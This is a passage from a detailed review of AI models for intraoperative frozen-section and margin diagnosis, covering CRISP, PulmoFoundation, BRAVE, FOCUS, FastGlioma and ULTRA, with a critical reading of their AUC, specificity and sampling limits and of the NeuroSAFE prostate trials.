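One remedy is further training on frozen slides. Zhao and colleagues started from Virchow2, a general model trained on a million slides. Retraining all of its 633 million parameters would have been expensive and might have erased much of what it could already do. They used low-rank adaptation instead, which keeps the original numbers and adds a small correction to some of them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, used the same method for a brain-tumour model, also called FOCUS, and give the formula:

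W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here W₀ is one of the model's original matrices, B and A are two thin matrices learned in training, r is the dimension they share, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries. With r = 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training sets only 16,000 numbers. Zhao and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16, and trained about 2 million parameters, 0.3% of the total.

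They then compared CRISP with the unadapted Virchow2. Both models got new final layers, trained on frozen slides from Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou. The table gives the AUC for detecting cancer in the six organs that those training slides covered:

| Source of the test slides | Virchow2 | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Zhongshan People's Hospital | 0.923 | 0.965 |
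| Nanfang Hospital, Guangzhou | 0.957 | 0.975 |
| Three other hospitals combined | 0.871 | 0.965 |

The adaptation made almost no difference at the hospital that supplied the training slides. Virchow2 evidently captures enough of a frozen section to find cancer in it, but it loses accuracy on slides from laboratories that freeze, stain or scan differently. The further training helped with those slides. Part of the gain may come from familiar equipment, because the three combined hospitals used the same make of scanner as one of the hospitals in CRISP's further training. But the further training also helped at Zhongshan, which mainly used a make of scanner that none of the training hospitals used.

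Training on a real variety of tissue seems to help a model more than imitating the look of frozen sections. When Liu and colleagues repeated their training with individual steps removed, they found that choosing a varied set of patches raised the average AUC by 0.0125, while blurring and recolouring them to resemble frozen sections raised it by only 0.0012.

The other remedy is to change the image itself. AI-FFPE, the tool by Ozyoruk and colleagues, does this by redrawing a frozen section in the style of a permanent one. *An end-to-end multifunctional AI platform for intraoperative diagnosis* (2025) describes a newer system called GAS, built from more than 6,700 whole-slide images. One module generates the permanent-style image, guided by written descriptions of permanent tissue. Another assesses the image's quality, and a third presents the results to the pathologist.

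GAS generates its images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This training rewards images that look real but can't directly reward accuracy, because nobody can both freeze a slice and embed it in wax for comparison. Liu and colleagues warn that translated images may contain artificial structures, and Zhao and colleagues question whether clinicians can trust them. Both teams were promoting an alternative, and neither tested its own model against an image generator.

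The concern about image generators is still valid because their mistakes appear in the picture the pathologist is reading. An adapted encoder that fails gives a wrong score but leaves the slide unchanged, so the pathologist can check the score against it. In the prospective study of GAS, pathologists became more confident, but that helps the patient only if the diagnosis is right.

### CRISP on 2,071 new patients

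Between November 2024 and July 2025, Zhao and colleagues ran CRISP on consecutive patients at the Sun Yat-sen centre, of whom 1,330 were having thyroid surgery, 391 breast surgery and 350 lung surgery. In this prospective observational study, the model processed cases as they arrived, but its output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers checked its diagnoses against permanent sections, with antibody stains and molecular tests. They did not retrain any part of the model for the study. They also used a different make of scanner from the one that had digitized most of the hospital's training slides, which made the test harder.

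The overall AUC was 0.975. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the positive cases, specificity was 80.9%, compared with 49.5% for Virchow2. These totals pool six tasks, three of which concern lymph nodes and breast margins. The other three ask whether a lump is malignant:

| Task | AUC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 0.991 | 95.5% |
| Breast nodules | 0.981 | 91.9% |
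| Thyroid nodules | 0.972 | 77.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the patients had thyroid surgery, so the pooled figures mostly reflect CRISP's accuracy on thyroid cases. The lung result is excellent, but its specificity is based on only 66 patients without cancer. CRISP classified 63 of them correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90% to 100%.

CRISP's accuracy did not depend on the skill of particular technicians. When Zhao and colleagues split the cases into 27 groups by who had made the slide, the AUC never fell below 0.948. However, some groups had fewer than ten patients, and all the technicians worked in the same laboratory.

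CRISP's most useful result may be for 371 patients whose frozen-section reports contained phrases such as "suspicious for" or "not excluded". The model had an AUC of 0.936 in these cases. It was right in 84.6% of them and wrong for about 57 patients, whereas it was right in about 94% of the other cases. CRISP is therefore informative on slides that pathologists found doubtful, but its error rate on them is nearly three times as high. When a pathologist defers the diagnosis in such a case, the patient has to wait and may need a second operation. A firm answer from the model would spare most of these patients the delay but would misdirect treatment for some of the rest, and the surgeon could not tell which ones.

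CRISP's answer agreed with the final diagnosis in about 1,918 of 2,071 patients, an overall accuracy of 92.6%. That is a good result, though calling every patient positive would have been right for 72% of them. Zhao and colleagues describe CRISP in their abstract as "directly informing surgical decisions in 92.6% of cases", but the study kept its output out of the patients' care, so it did not inform any of those decisions.

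A correct frozen-section diagnosis often does not change the operation. In the survey by Zarbo and colleagues, pathologists' frozen-section results changed it in 39% of cases. To learn how many operations CRISP would have changed, and how many for the better, researchers would have to record each surgeon's plan before and after the surgeon saw the model's output. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a study in which the model can affect care is still needed.

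### Lung, breast, thyroid and brain

Other teams have built models for a single organ. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, used 39,503 slides to adapt Virchow2 to lung tissue, creating PulmoFoundation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, built a similar model for the breast, BRAVE, with 57,271 slides. Both teams also covered biopsies and permanent sections, but the table shows only the frozen-section results, as AUCs.

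| Model | Task | Original hospital | Other hospitals | Later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulmoFoundation | Malignant or benign lung tissue | 0.986 | 0.999 and 0.970 | 0.970 |
| BRAVE | Malignant or benign breast tissue | 0.999 | 0.943 (average of three) | 0.970 |
| FOCUS | Eleven brain diagnoses, averaged | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.955 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | Malignant or benign thyroid tissue | 0.998 | Not tested | Not tested |

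BRAVE and FOCUS both scored about 0.05 lower at other hospitals. The near-perfect thyroid score comes from 436 slides at one hospital, so it is a poor predictor of how that model would score elsewhere. The results for later patients are reassuring because the researchers had finished their models before those cases were collected. PulmoFoundation's figure comes from 271 frozen-section cases at Nanfang Hospital and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.940 to 0.993.

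PulmoFoundation took a median of 83.6 seconds to process a scanned frozen section on a single graphics card. Scanning adds to that time, and Liu and colleagues report 60 to 90 seconds for their own slides. An answer could be ready about three minutes after the technician finishes the slide. A pathologist usually takes five to ten minutes, which can double if a senior colleague has to look, according to Liu and colleagues.

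Surgeons also want to know how far a lung cancer has progressed. An adenocarcinoma in situ has not invaded, a minimally invasive one has barely begun to, and an invasive one may require removing a whole lobe. Guo and colleagues write that removing a wedge of lung may be enough for the two early kinds if the tumour is under 2 cm. PulmoFoundation separated the three with an AUC of 0.885, averaged over the classes, compared with 0.852 for Virchow2. This is clearly worse than its score for telling benign from malignant. The three-way distinction matters more for deciding how much lung to remove, but it was the least tested of the lung tasks. Guo and colleagues tested it only on past cases from Nanfang Hospital and left it out of their prospective study. Li and Yao tested another model for this cancer, CryoPath, at several centres in *A deep learning model for intraoperative diagnosis of lung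 adenocarcinoma*.

The thyroid results don't cover the hardest cases, because Wang and colleagues left out follicular neoplasms, the tumours that make frozen sections so unreliable for indeterminate nodules. Their model mostly had to separate papillary cancer from goitre and inflammation, which pathologists already do well. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had CRISP sort thyroid slides into papillary cancer, benign tissue and a third class for all follicular-patterned tumours. The third class is sensible for an operating room, because the surgeon then knows that the answer will have to wait.

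Diagnosis is difficult in the brain because there are so many possibilities. Liu and colleagues arranged them in a tree with four levels, from tumour or no tumour down to the exact subtype. Although its average AUC was 0.969, FOCUS identified the exact subtype correctly in 70.2% of the test slides from its own hospital. Many of these subtypes are defined by mutations that no pathologist can see on a frozen section, and the surgeon can usually proceed without knowing the exact subtype.

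Lymphoma is the exception, because surgeons generally avoid removing much of it. CRISP identified 64 of 66 brain lymphomas. The pathologists in the Norwegian study by Tofte and colleagues identified 4 of 13, but they had to choose among all possible brain diagnoses, while CRISP only had to classify each slide as lymphoma or not.

Liu and colleagues also tested FOCUS on 102 harder slides, for which the scan or the frozen-section report had left it unclear whether the tumour was lymphoma. FOCUS found 78 of the 81 lymphomas. Its overall accuracy of 90.2% implies that it also labelled 7 of the 21 other tumours as lymphoma. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error could lead a surgeon to stop operating on a tumour that should be removed.

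### What the AUC hides

In CRISP's prospective study, 1,491 patients were positive and 580 negative. With the cut-off set for 90% sensitivity, specificity was 97.2%, so the model would miss about 149 positive patients and raise about 16 false alarms. At 95% sensitivity, it would miss about 75 and raise about 111. The AUC is 0.975 at either cut-off. A surgeon about to remove an organ would probably prefer the cut-off with fewer false alarms, while one deciding whether it is safe to stop might accept more of them to miss fewer positive patients.

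The effect grows when cancer is less common. The table applies both cut-offs to 1,000 patients:

| Share with cancer | Sensitivity / specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% / 80.9% | 30 | 76 | 88% | 92% |
| 60% | 90% / 97.2% | 60 | 11 | 98% | 87% |
| 10% | 95% / 80.9% | 5 | 172 | 36% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% / 97.2% | 10 | 25 | 78% | 99% |

In a hospital where 60% of cases are malignant, 570 of the 646 positive results at the more sensitive cut-off would be correct, so a surgeon could take them seriously. In a hospital where 10% are malignant, only 95 of 267 would be correct, and nearly two out of three patients with a positive result would have no cancer. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals, which is generous because a hospital with fewer cancers will often also have a different mix of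 benign disease.

Liu and colleagues pooled all their cohorts and found that FOCUS had a specificity of 81.3% for brain lymphoma at 95% sensitivity. In the Norwegian series, 13 of 558 tumours were lymphomas. If FOCUS performed the same way there, it would detect about 12 of them and produce about 102 false positives, so only about one in nine positive results would be correct. The Norwegian pathologists made no false-positive diagnoses of lymphoma.

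A small difference in AUC can also accompany a large difference in specificity. Zhao and colleagues trained a general cancer detector on six organs and tested it on others, including the cervix, pancreas and bile duct. The AUC fell only from 0.974 in the familiar organs to 0.946 in the new ones, but at 95% sensitivity, the share of benign cases flagged as cancer rose from 12% to 30%. They also tested whether CRISP could recognise parathyroid glands, which surgeons sometimes remove by accident during thyroid operations. Its AUC stayed above 0.9, but at 95% sensitivity in outside hospitals, its specificity was only 55.9%.

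All these specificities are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses when they chose the cut-off that gives exactly 95% sensitivity. A hospital has to choose the cut-off in advance. Xu and colleagues did this for BRAVE. Their cut-off missed no cancers in 101 past cases but missed some in new patients.

### Whose slides, and compared with whom?

Zhao and colleagues accepted a case, including in their prospective study, only if the slide held identifiable tissue and the scan was free of blurring and similar faults. Liu and colleagues also excluded slides with major scanning faults. These rules still allowed ice holes, folds and other freezing damage, so the models had to read imperfect tissue. But during an operation, a blurred scan causes delay, and the model cannot read a slide that will not scan. If 5% of cases could not be scanned, a model with 95% sensitivity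 would find only about 90% of the cancers that passed through the laboratory.

*AI-augmented intraoperative decision-making workflows in diffuse midline glioma biopsy using cryosection pathology* takes the opposite approach. Its model, CryoAID, is meant for difficult slides too, including those that experts had rejected as inadequate during biopsies of a tumour deep in the brain. A rejected slide can delay the operation by more than 30 minutes and put the patient through another pass of the needle, so there is much to gain from making a diagnosis from it. The risk is that the experts may have been right that the tissue was not good enough for one.

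The studies used many slides, but from a narrow sample of hospitals. All eight hospitals that contributed to CRISP are in Guangdong province in southern China. The American archive supplied training slides, but Zhao and colleagues tested CRISP prospectively only at the Sun Yat-sen centre. FOCUS was trained for diagnosis and first tested in Beijing, and its outside test was in the neighbouring province of Hebei. Hao Chen's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology helped to develop CRISP, PulmoFoundation and BRAVE, so these are not three independent confirmations of the method. Nanfang Hospital, where Guo and colleagues ran their prospective study, was also one of CRISP's outside test sites.

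This matters more because frozen sections don't look the same everywhere. Priemer and colleagues found that two ways of freezing the same brain tumour left holes of very different sizes, and Virchow2 lost much of its accuracy from one hospital to another in the same province. Zhao and colleagues themselves call for tests in other regions and populations.

Most of these papers also compare their model with other models, but the more relevant comparison for a surgeon is with the pathologist who already reads the frozen sections. At 95% sensitivity, CRISP's specificity was 63% higher than Virchow2's in relative terms. At the Indian cancer centre, Sameer and colleagues found that pathologists' frozen-section reports had a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 99.3%. CRISP had a specificity of 97.2% at nearly the same sensitivity, which would mean about four times as many false positives.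 This comparison is rough because the patients and organs were different and the Indian specificity depends on a single false positive. It does show that a model can perform much better than other models without improving on current practice.

PulmoFoundation did better in this kind of comparison. With the cut-off set for a specificity of at least 99%, it missed 3 of 60 malignant slides at Nanfang Hospital and 2 of 204 at another hospital, though Guo and colleagues again set the cut-off knowing the correct diagnoses. Some researchers have also compared models with pathologists on the same slides. On 100 breast frozen sections, BRAVE alone averaged 95.5% across sensitivity and specificity, and eight unaided pathologists averaged 90.0%. The pathologists saw only the slides, whereas in a real operation they could also have examined the specimen, asked the surgeon questions, cut deeper into the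 block or deferred the diagnosis.

A model helps most when it is right and the pathologist is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested FOCUS on 66 brain cases in which the original frozen-section diagnosis disagreed with the final one. FOCUS scored 0.637 on these cases and 0.865 on its full test set, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for the right broad category. It got many of the 66 cases at least partly right, so it could have corrected some of the original errors. But these cases were harder for the model too, perhaps because some of the original mistakes were sampling errors.

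## Can AI tell the surgeon that the margin is clear?

A margin is harder for a model to judge than a tumour because most of the cut surface never reaches a slide. A slide from an obvious lump usually contains some of the abnormal tissue. At a margin, the pathologist is looking for remaining tumour that may be a fraction of a millimetre across, on a surface that can be as large as a playing card.

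### Sampling the cut edge

Laboratory staff usually paint the outside of the specimen with ink, often in a different colour for each side. The ink stays on the tissue and marks the true edge on the slide. The pathologist can then cut parallel to the edge or perpendicular to it.

A parallel cut shaves a thin layer from the specimen's surface. The slide shows a broad patch of the edge, and cancer anywhere on it usually counts as a positive margin. A perpendicular cut goes into the specimen from the outside, so the slide shows ink along one side and the tumour further in, and the pathologist can measure the distance between them. But a perpendicular slice 2 cm long and 5 micrometres thick includes only 0.001 cm² of the surface, while a 1 cm by 2 cm shave includes two thousand times as much.

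Margin tissue can come from the removed specimen or from the wound bed, the raw surface left in the patient. On the specimen, the pathologist can see and feel where the tumour comes closest to the edge and sample there. A surgeon who takes pieces from the wound bed knows exactly where each came from, but the pieces are small, and a clear one does not rule out tumour at the edge a centimetre away.

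"Clear" also means different things in different cancers. These are common definitions:

| Cancer | Usual meaning of a clear margin |
|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | No tumour touching the ink |
| Breast cancer confined to the milk ducts | At least 2 mm between tumour and ink |
| Mouth cancer | At least 5 mm |
| Rectal cancer, outer margin | More than 1 mm |
| Prostate cancer | No tumour touching the ink |
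| Glioma | No agreed definition, because tumour cells spread through brain that looks normal |

A tumour 1 mm from the ink is therefore clear in invasive breast cancer but too close if the cancer is confined to the ducts. A model that reports only whether a slide contains cancer cannot distinguish these cases. On a parallel shave, its result is close to what the surgeon needs. On a perpendicular slice, it could flag a clear margin because of tumour at the far end of the slide, 8 mm from the ink. A hospital should not rely on accuracy figures from one that cuts margins the other way.

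### How much of the surface reaches a slide?

Suppose a surgeon removes a ball of tissue 4 cm across. Its surface is π × 4², or about 50 cm². The pathologist freezes six parallel shaves of 2 cm² each, which together cover 12 cm², or 24% of the surface. Even a perfect reading of all six slides would leave the other 76% unexamined.

The table gives the chance of finding a single tiny spot of cancer at a random place on that surface. Sensitivity here is the chance that the reader recognises the spot if it is on a slide.

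| Shaves | Surface sampled | Sensitivity of the reader | Chance of finding the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 90% | 21% |
| 6 | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| 8 | 32% | 90% | 29% |
| 12 | 48% | 90% | 43% |

Replacing a good reader with a perfect one adds two to three percentage points, while taking two more shaves adds about seven. If AI helps with margins, it may be mainly by reading slides fast enough for the laboratory to freeze more pieces, though technicians would still have to prepare every slide.

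Pathologists do better than the table's figures because they don't sample at random. If cancer reaches the edge in three separate spots, the chance that at least one falls within the six shaves also rises, to 56%. But a surgeon who learns of only one spot will go back for that one and may leave the other two behind.

If the margin contains cancer, the surgeon also has to find the matching spot in the wound. A specimen shrinks and sags once it is out of the body, and the wound changes shape too. Surgeons therefore mark the specimen with stitches so that the pathologist can describe a position. Some also fix matching numbered tags to the specimen and the wound, or ask the pathologist to come to the operating room and point to the spot. If the surgeon then removes an extra piece 2 cm wide but centres it more than 1 cm away from the cancer, the piece will miss it.

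When the permanent section of that extra piece contains no cancer, the frozen-section report may have been a false alarm, the first operation may have removed the last of the tumour, or the surgeon may have cut in the wrong place. Researchers will underrate the test if they count every such case as a false positive, and overrate it if they assume the tumour was already gone.

### Models that read frozen breast margins

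CRISP, the general frozen-section model, did very well on stored slides of breast margins. Zhao and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.992 and, with the cut-off set for 95% sensitivity, a specificity of 90.7%. They scored each slide separately, but a patient usually has several. If a patient has six slides, all clear, the chance that the model classifies all six as clear is 0.907⁶, or 56%. The other 44% of such patients would get at least one false alarm, and each false alarm could lead the surgeon to remove healthy breast tissue.

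That calculation treats the six results as independent. A patient with one false alarm will probably have others, so fewer patients would be affected. Still, a specificity that would be respectable for a single lump is too low for a set of margins. At a specificity of 99% per slide, the share of patients with a false alarm would fall to 6%.

Margins were also one of the six tasks in CRISP's prospective study. Among patients with uncertain frozen-section reports, the AUC for margins was 0.047 lower than across all margin cases, the largest drop of any task.

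BRAVE, the breast model, did less well. Xu and colleagues developed its margin test on 478 cases from one hospital, 132 of them positive, and set aside about a fifth for testing. The AUC on those was 0.927 (95% confidence interval 0.862 to 0.981). On another 478 cases from two other hospitals, the AUC averaged 0.941. It was 0.973 at one of them, so it must have been near 0.91 at the other.

The gap between 0.992 and 0.927 is surprising because both models started from the same network, Virchow2, and were trained in much the same way. Their test cases and units of scoring differed, though. BRAVE pools all the slides from a case into a single result, which avoids the multiplying false alarms described above. But a surgeon who learns only that there is cancer at one of the margins doesn't know where to cut, so someone still has to work out which slide raised the score.

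BRAVE performed better than CRISP on one group of difficult cases. At the hospital where it scored 0.973 overall, it perfectly ranked the margin cases that had needed extra antibody stains, with an AUC of 1.000 and a confidence interval from 1.000 to 1.000. That interval does not show how uncertain the result is, because resampling perfectly ranked cases always produces another perfect ranking, however few cases there are.

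Xu and colleagues also ran BRAVE on 128 new margin cases at the hospital that had supplied the training cases. This adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because the CRISP and BRAVE studies evidently included almost the same patients. Both recruited breast patients from November 2024 to July 2025 under the same trial registration number, with 391 patients in one and 390 in the other.

A separate analysis shows that BRAVE is far from clearing margins by itself. Xu and colleagues chose a cut-off low enough that the model missed no positive case in the internal test set, then applied it unchanged to cases from other hospitals. Cases that scored below it could, in theory, skip the pathologist. When the task was to decide whether a breast lump was malignant, 53.3% of the outside cases fell below the cut-off. For margins, only 8.8% did (about 42 of 478), so a pathologist would still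 have to read more than nine in ten.

Xu and colleagues call the low figure clinically reasonable because a margin result determines whether the surgeon removes more tissue, and so requires caution. But they chose the cut-off by the same rule for both tasks, so the low figure suggests that BRAVE scores many clear margins as high as some positive ones. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the cancer left at an edge may be a tiny cluster of cells, which is easily lost among hundreds of patches.

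In their prospective study of ruling out cases, the researchers tested BRAVE on the malignancy task but did not test the margin cut-off. Their work therefore doesn't show how often BRAVE would wrongly clear a new patient's margin at a cut-off fixed in advance.

### Looking at fresh tissue instead

Each frozen section takes about ten minutes to prepare, so researchers have looked for ways to examine tissue without freezing it. A microscope that works on fresh tissue avoids ice damage and can leave the sample intact for the permanent section. It might also cover more of the surface.

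Stimulated Raman histology makes its image from the natural vibrations of chemical bonds. The microscope shines two laser beams on the tissue. When the difference between their frequencies matches the frequency at which a bond vibrates, energy passes from one beam to the other, and a detector measures the change. With wavelengths in nanometres, the difference in waves per centimetre is:

Δν = 10,000,000 × (1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂)

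The microscope used by Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, keeps one beam at 790 nm and tunes the other between 1,015 and 1,050 nm. When the second beam is at about 1,020 nm, the beams' wavenumbers differ by 2,850 per centimetre, which picks out a bond abundant in fats. At about 1,028 nm, the difference is 2,930, which picks out a bond abundant in proteins. Software then colours the fat and protein maps to resemble an ordinary pink and blue slide. The method has already been tried on diagnosis, a larger question than margins. *Novel intraoperative strategies for enhancing tumor control* describes a 278-patient trial that compared it with pathologists in diagnosing brain tumours.

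Optical coherence tomography works more like ultrasound, with light in place of sound. The instrument splits a beam, sends half into the tissue and half to a mirror, and recombines the light that returns. The two halves interfere only if they travelled almost the same distance, which reveals how deep each reflection came from. The smallest difference in depth the instrument can resolve is about 0.44 λ²/Δλ, where λ is the beam's central wavelength and Δλ is its range of wavelengths. For a typical infrared source at 1,300 nm with a range of 100 nm, this is about 7.5 micrometres, roughly the width of a red blood cell.

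That resolution is enough to distinguish fat, ducts and solid tissue to a depth of about a millimetre, but it shows little detail inside a cell. *Ultrarapid deep 3D histology enables intraoperative mapping of glioma infiltration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this resolution and the lack of chemical information as the method's main weaknesses for pathology. The paper argues for Raman imaging, but its criticisms are physically sound for the ordinary instrument. Full-field optical coherence tomography captures a whole image at once with a camera and can reach a resolution of about a micrometre, but over a smaller depth.

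In hyperspectral imaging, a camera photographs the specimen at dozens or hundreds of wavelengths, and a model classifies each point by its spectrum. The images lack cellular detail, but one exposure can cover the whole face of a specimen, which makes the technique attractive for large head and neck resections. However, the camera records light from the tissue beneath the surface along with light from the surface itself, and blood alters the spectrum. The images are better suited to showing the pathologist where to take a frozen section than to establishing that a margin is clear.

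Fresh-tissue microscopes do not automatically solve the sampling problem. Here are two Raman systems applied to the 50 cm² surface of the earlier example, ignoring the time it takes to load and turn the specimen:

| System | Tissue in one image | Imaging time | Needed for the whole surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman histology, full resolution | 1 to 10 mm² | About 100 seconds | At least 500 images, or 14 hours |
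| Raman histology, fast mode | 1 to 10 mm² | About 10 seconds | At least 500 images, or 83 minutes |
| Three-dimensional Raman method | About 1 mm³ | About 30 minutes, including preparation | About 5,000 cubes |

The fast Raman mode comes closest to being practical, and a surgeon could use it on many small samples while a frozen section was still in the cryostat. But the gain so far is in speed. A single 2 cm² frozen shave still covers twenty times as much surface as the largest of these Raman images.

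### Finding the edge of a glioma

Raman margin studies are most advanced in the brain. A surgeon removing a glioma can't take a safety margin of healthy tissue, because that tissue may control speech or movement, and the tumour often has no sharp edge. The surgeon instead needs to know how much tumour remains in the wall of the cavity.

Kondepudi and colleagues built a model called FastGlioma to answer this question. The surgeon takes a small piece from the cavity wall, a technician puts it in the microscope beside the operating table, and the model gives a score from 0 for normal brain to 1 for dense tumour. They first trained the model without labels on about 4 million image fields from more than 11,000 specimens. They then tuned it on only about 100 images that three neuropathologists had graded as normal, possible tumour, sparse tumour or dense tumour. During tuning, the model learned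 to put pairs of images in order of grade, which lets it learn more from a small set than learning each grade separately.

Researchers tested the AI on 1,505 images from 220 patients in San Francisco, New York and Vienna. The AUC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.921 overall and lowest in Vienna, at 0.886. Switching to the fast mode lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so a surgeon could use it to check several places without a long wait.

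For 129 of these patients, Kondepudi and colleagues also had data from two aids that surgeons already use, MRI-guided navigation and a drug that makes tumour glow under blue light. They simulated a trial to compare how well each method would have recognised dense tumour. FastGlioma missed it at least once in 5 patients, and the existing aids did so in 31. The AUC was 0.981 for FastGlioma, 0.890 for fluorescence and 0.763 for the better of two MRI signs.

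These results are impressive, but the second comparison was easier than it looks because it included only normal brain and dense tumour, leaving out the two grades in between. Sparse tumour is common at the edge of a glioma and is where surgeons most need help. The miss count also doesn't include false alarms, which in the brain could lead a surgeon to remove working tissue. The existing aids, fluorescence and MRI, can show the surgeon a whole region, while FastGlioma assesses only the piece someone has chosen to remove. The 129 patients had 624 specimens between them, an average of just under five each. At 10 mm² per specimen, that is about half a square centimetre per patient.

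Kondepudi and colleagues write that FastGlioma comes close to "nearly eliminating the potential risk" of leaving dense tumour behind. The simulation can't support this, because no surgeon removed or spared tissue based on the model's output, and the model could not detect tumour in places that nobody sampled. One member of the team works for the microscope's manufacturer, another reason for an outside trial.

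The newer method from Liu, Li and colleagues, called ULTRA, images deeper into each sample. Light normally scatters after 100 to 300 micrometres in tissue. They soak the piece for up to ten minutes at 60 °C in a solution that loosens cell membranes and makes the tissue transparent, so the microscope can image it to a depth of a millimetre. Three AI models then process the images. One removes the noise from the deeper layers, another predicts the protein image from the fat image, and the last converts the result into the colours of a permanent section. The pathologist gets a stack of slices through about 1 mm³ of tissue in half an hour.

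In one sample from the edge of a glioblastoma, the fastest-growing type of glioma, two pathologists looked at single slices from the stack. Both failed to recognise tumour in slices from roughly 200 to 350 micrometres down, although neighbouring slices contained tumour. Their miss rates were 20% and 23%. This is a direct example of the sampling errors that audits of frozen sections find. The figures come from one small piece of one tumour, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen.

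ULTRA also found tumour in four samples that other methods had shown as unclear or normal. Two came from swollen brain, where MRI can't distinguish tumour from fluid. The other two came from areas that looked normal on the navigation system and showed no important function on electrical testing. A surgeon could plausibly have removed more tissue from those two areas, but in the swollen brain the decision would also depend on what that part of the brain does.

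LabMedica's *30-Minute 3D Histology Tool Supports Intraoperative Glioma Margin Assessment* (2026) reports a study of 17 patients in which a model using the full volume had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.909 for one using single slices. However, the training labels are a weak point, because Liu, Li and colleagues derived them from a map of cell density. A few tumour cells scattered through normal brain hardly change that density. Kondepudi and colleagues found that methods based on cell density did much worse than FastGlioma, particularly where tumour was sparse. Where tumour cells are sparsest, ULTRA may therefore draw a glioma's boundary less accurately than the AUC suggests.

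The colours and part of the detail in ULTRA's images also come from generative models, which raises the same worry as software that redraws frozen sections. In this case, the researchers could compare the predicted protein signals with real ones from the same fields, and they found close agreement. They also showed that the tissue remained fit for antibody stains and genetic tests, so the laboratory can still make a permanent section from the piece that the model analysed, an advantage over a frozen block that the technician has cut away.

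For now, few hospitals have the microscopes, and the noise-removing model is slow. ecancer's *Seeing tumour boundaries in 3D within 30 minutes* says that ULTRA still needs large prospective studies in real operations.

### Does acting on the result help the patient?

Finding more tumour at the edge is useful only if the patient ends up better off, which the AUCs reported for CRISP and BRAVE don't measure. A device that calls many breast margins positive will reduce second operations, because surgeons will remove more tissue the first time. Some surgeons get a similar effect without a device by routinely shaving an extra layer from every wall of the cavity. A fair trial of a margin device would therefore need to compare it with routine shaving and count both second operations and the volume of breast removed.

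The best evidence that acting on a margin result can help comes from prostate surgery without AI. The nerves that control erections run in two bundles along the sides of the prostate. Removing them may leave the patient impotent, but peeling the prostate away from them may leave cancer behind. In a technique called NeuroSAFE, the surgeon spares the nerves and sends the prostate to the laboratory while the operation continues. A pathologist examines frozen sections from the side of the gland that lay against the nerves. If cancer reaches that edge, the surgeon removes more tissue there.

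This avoids much of the sampling problem because the pathologist only has to assess the strip that bears on one decision, rather than the entire surface, and can examine that strip thoroughly. The surgeon also knows where to return if the result is positive.

*Effect of NeuroSAFE-guided RARP versus standard RARP on erectile function* (Dinneen, Almeida-Magana and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the technique at five British hospitals. The trial recruited 407 men who had good erections and whose prostate cancer had not spread, and 381 of them had the operation. Frozen sections guided the nerve-sparing in one group, while surgeons followed a plan made beforehand in the other.

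| Outcome | NeuroSAFE | Standard surgery | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erectile function at 12 months, five questions (higher is better) | 12.7 | 9.7 | 3.18 (1.62 to 4.75) |
| Erectile function at 12 months, six questions (higher is better) | 15.3 | 11.5 | 3.92 (2.01 to 5.83) |
| Incontinence score at 3 months (lower is better) | Lower | Higher | −1.41 (−2.42 to −0.41) |
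| Incontinence score at 6 months (lower is better) | Similar | Similar | −0.37 (−1.35 to 0.62) |

Men needed at least 22 of 25 points on the five-question score to enter the trial, so both groups lost a great deal of function, though the NeuroSAFE group lost less. The continence benefit had faded by six months. Serious complications were rare in both groups, affecting six men in one and five in the other.

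The patients did not know which group they were in, which matters because they scored themselves. But surgeons told them after the operation whether the nerves had been spared, which might have influenced some answers. About one man in ten also had no score at 12 months. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a difference of three points.

The benefit was greatest among men who would not otherwise have kept the nerves on both sides. The frozen section helped mainly by letting surgeons leave in place tissue they would have removed as a precaution.

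It is less certain whether this is equally safe for controlling the cancer. The trial's main outcomes were erections and continence, and its median follow-up of about a year is too short to judge recurrence. The best information on cancer outcomes comes from a Dutch study, *NeuroSAFE in radical prostatectomy increases the rate of nerve-sparing surgery* (van der Slot, den Bakker and colleagues, 2022), which compared 959 men who had the technique with 797 who did not.

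Among patients whose cancer was confined to the prostate, surgeons spared nerves in 93% of those who had NeuroSAFE and 76% of those who did not. Where the cancer had grown beyond the gland, the figures were 83% and 55%. Even so, positive margins were not more common with NeuroSAFE. In the more advanced group, they were less common (42% compared with 51%), though across all patients the adjusted difference could have been due to chance.

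Recurrence, which doctors detect from a rising blood marker, was also less frequent after NeuroSAFE, with a hazard ratio of 0.62. The frozen sections should not get credit for all of that reduction, because the comparison group came from earlier operations and other aspects of care may have improved since. If the technique had cut recurrence by more than a third through better margins, the margins should have differed more clearly between the groups. The safer conclusion is that sparing more nerves with this check did no visible harm.

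A model that read these sections accurately could help more hospitals offer NeuroSAFE, which requires a pathologist to read many slides during each operation. But the model would need very high specificity, because a positive result sends the surgeon back to the tissue around the nerves, and a false alarm can lead to the removal of nerves that could have been spared. If each side of the prostate produced ten clear slides and the model had a specificity of 99% on each, about one side in ten would still get a false alarm. A pathologist would have to confirm every positive slide before the surgeon removed more tissue.

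## Can AI settle whether lymph nodes should be removed?

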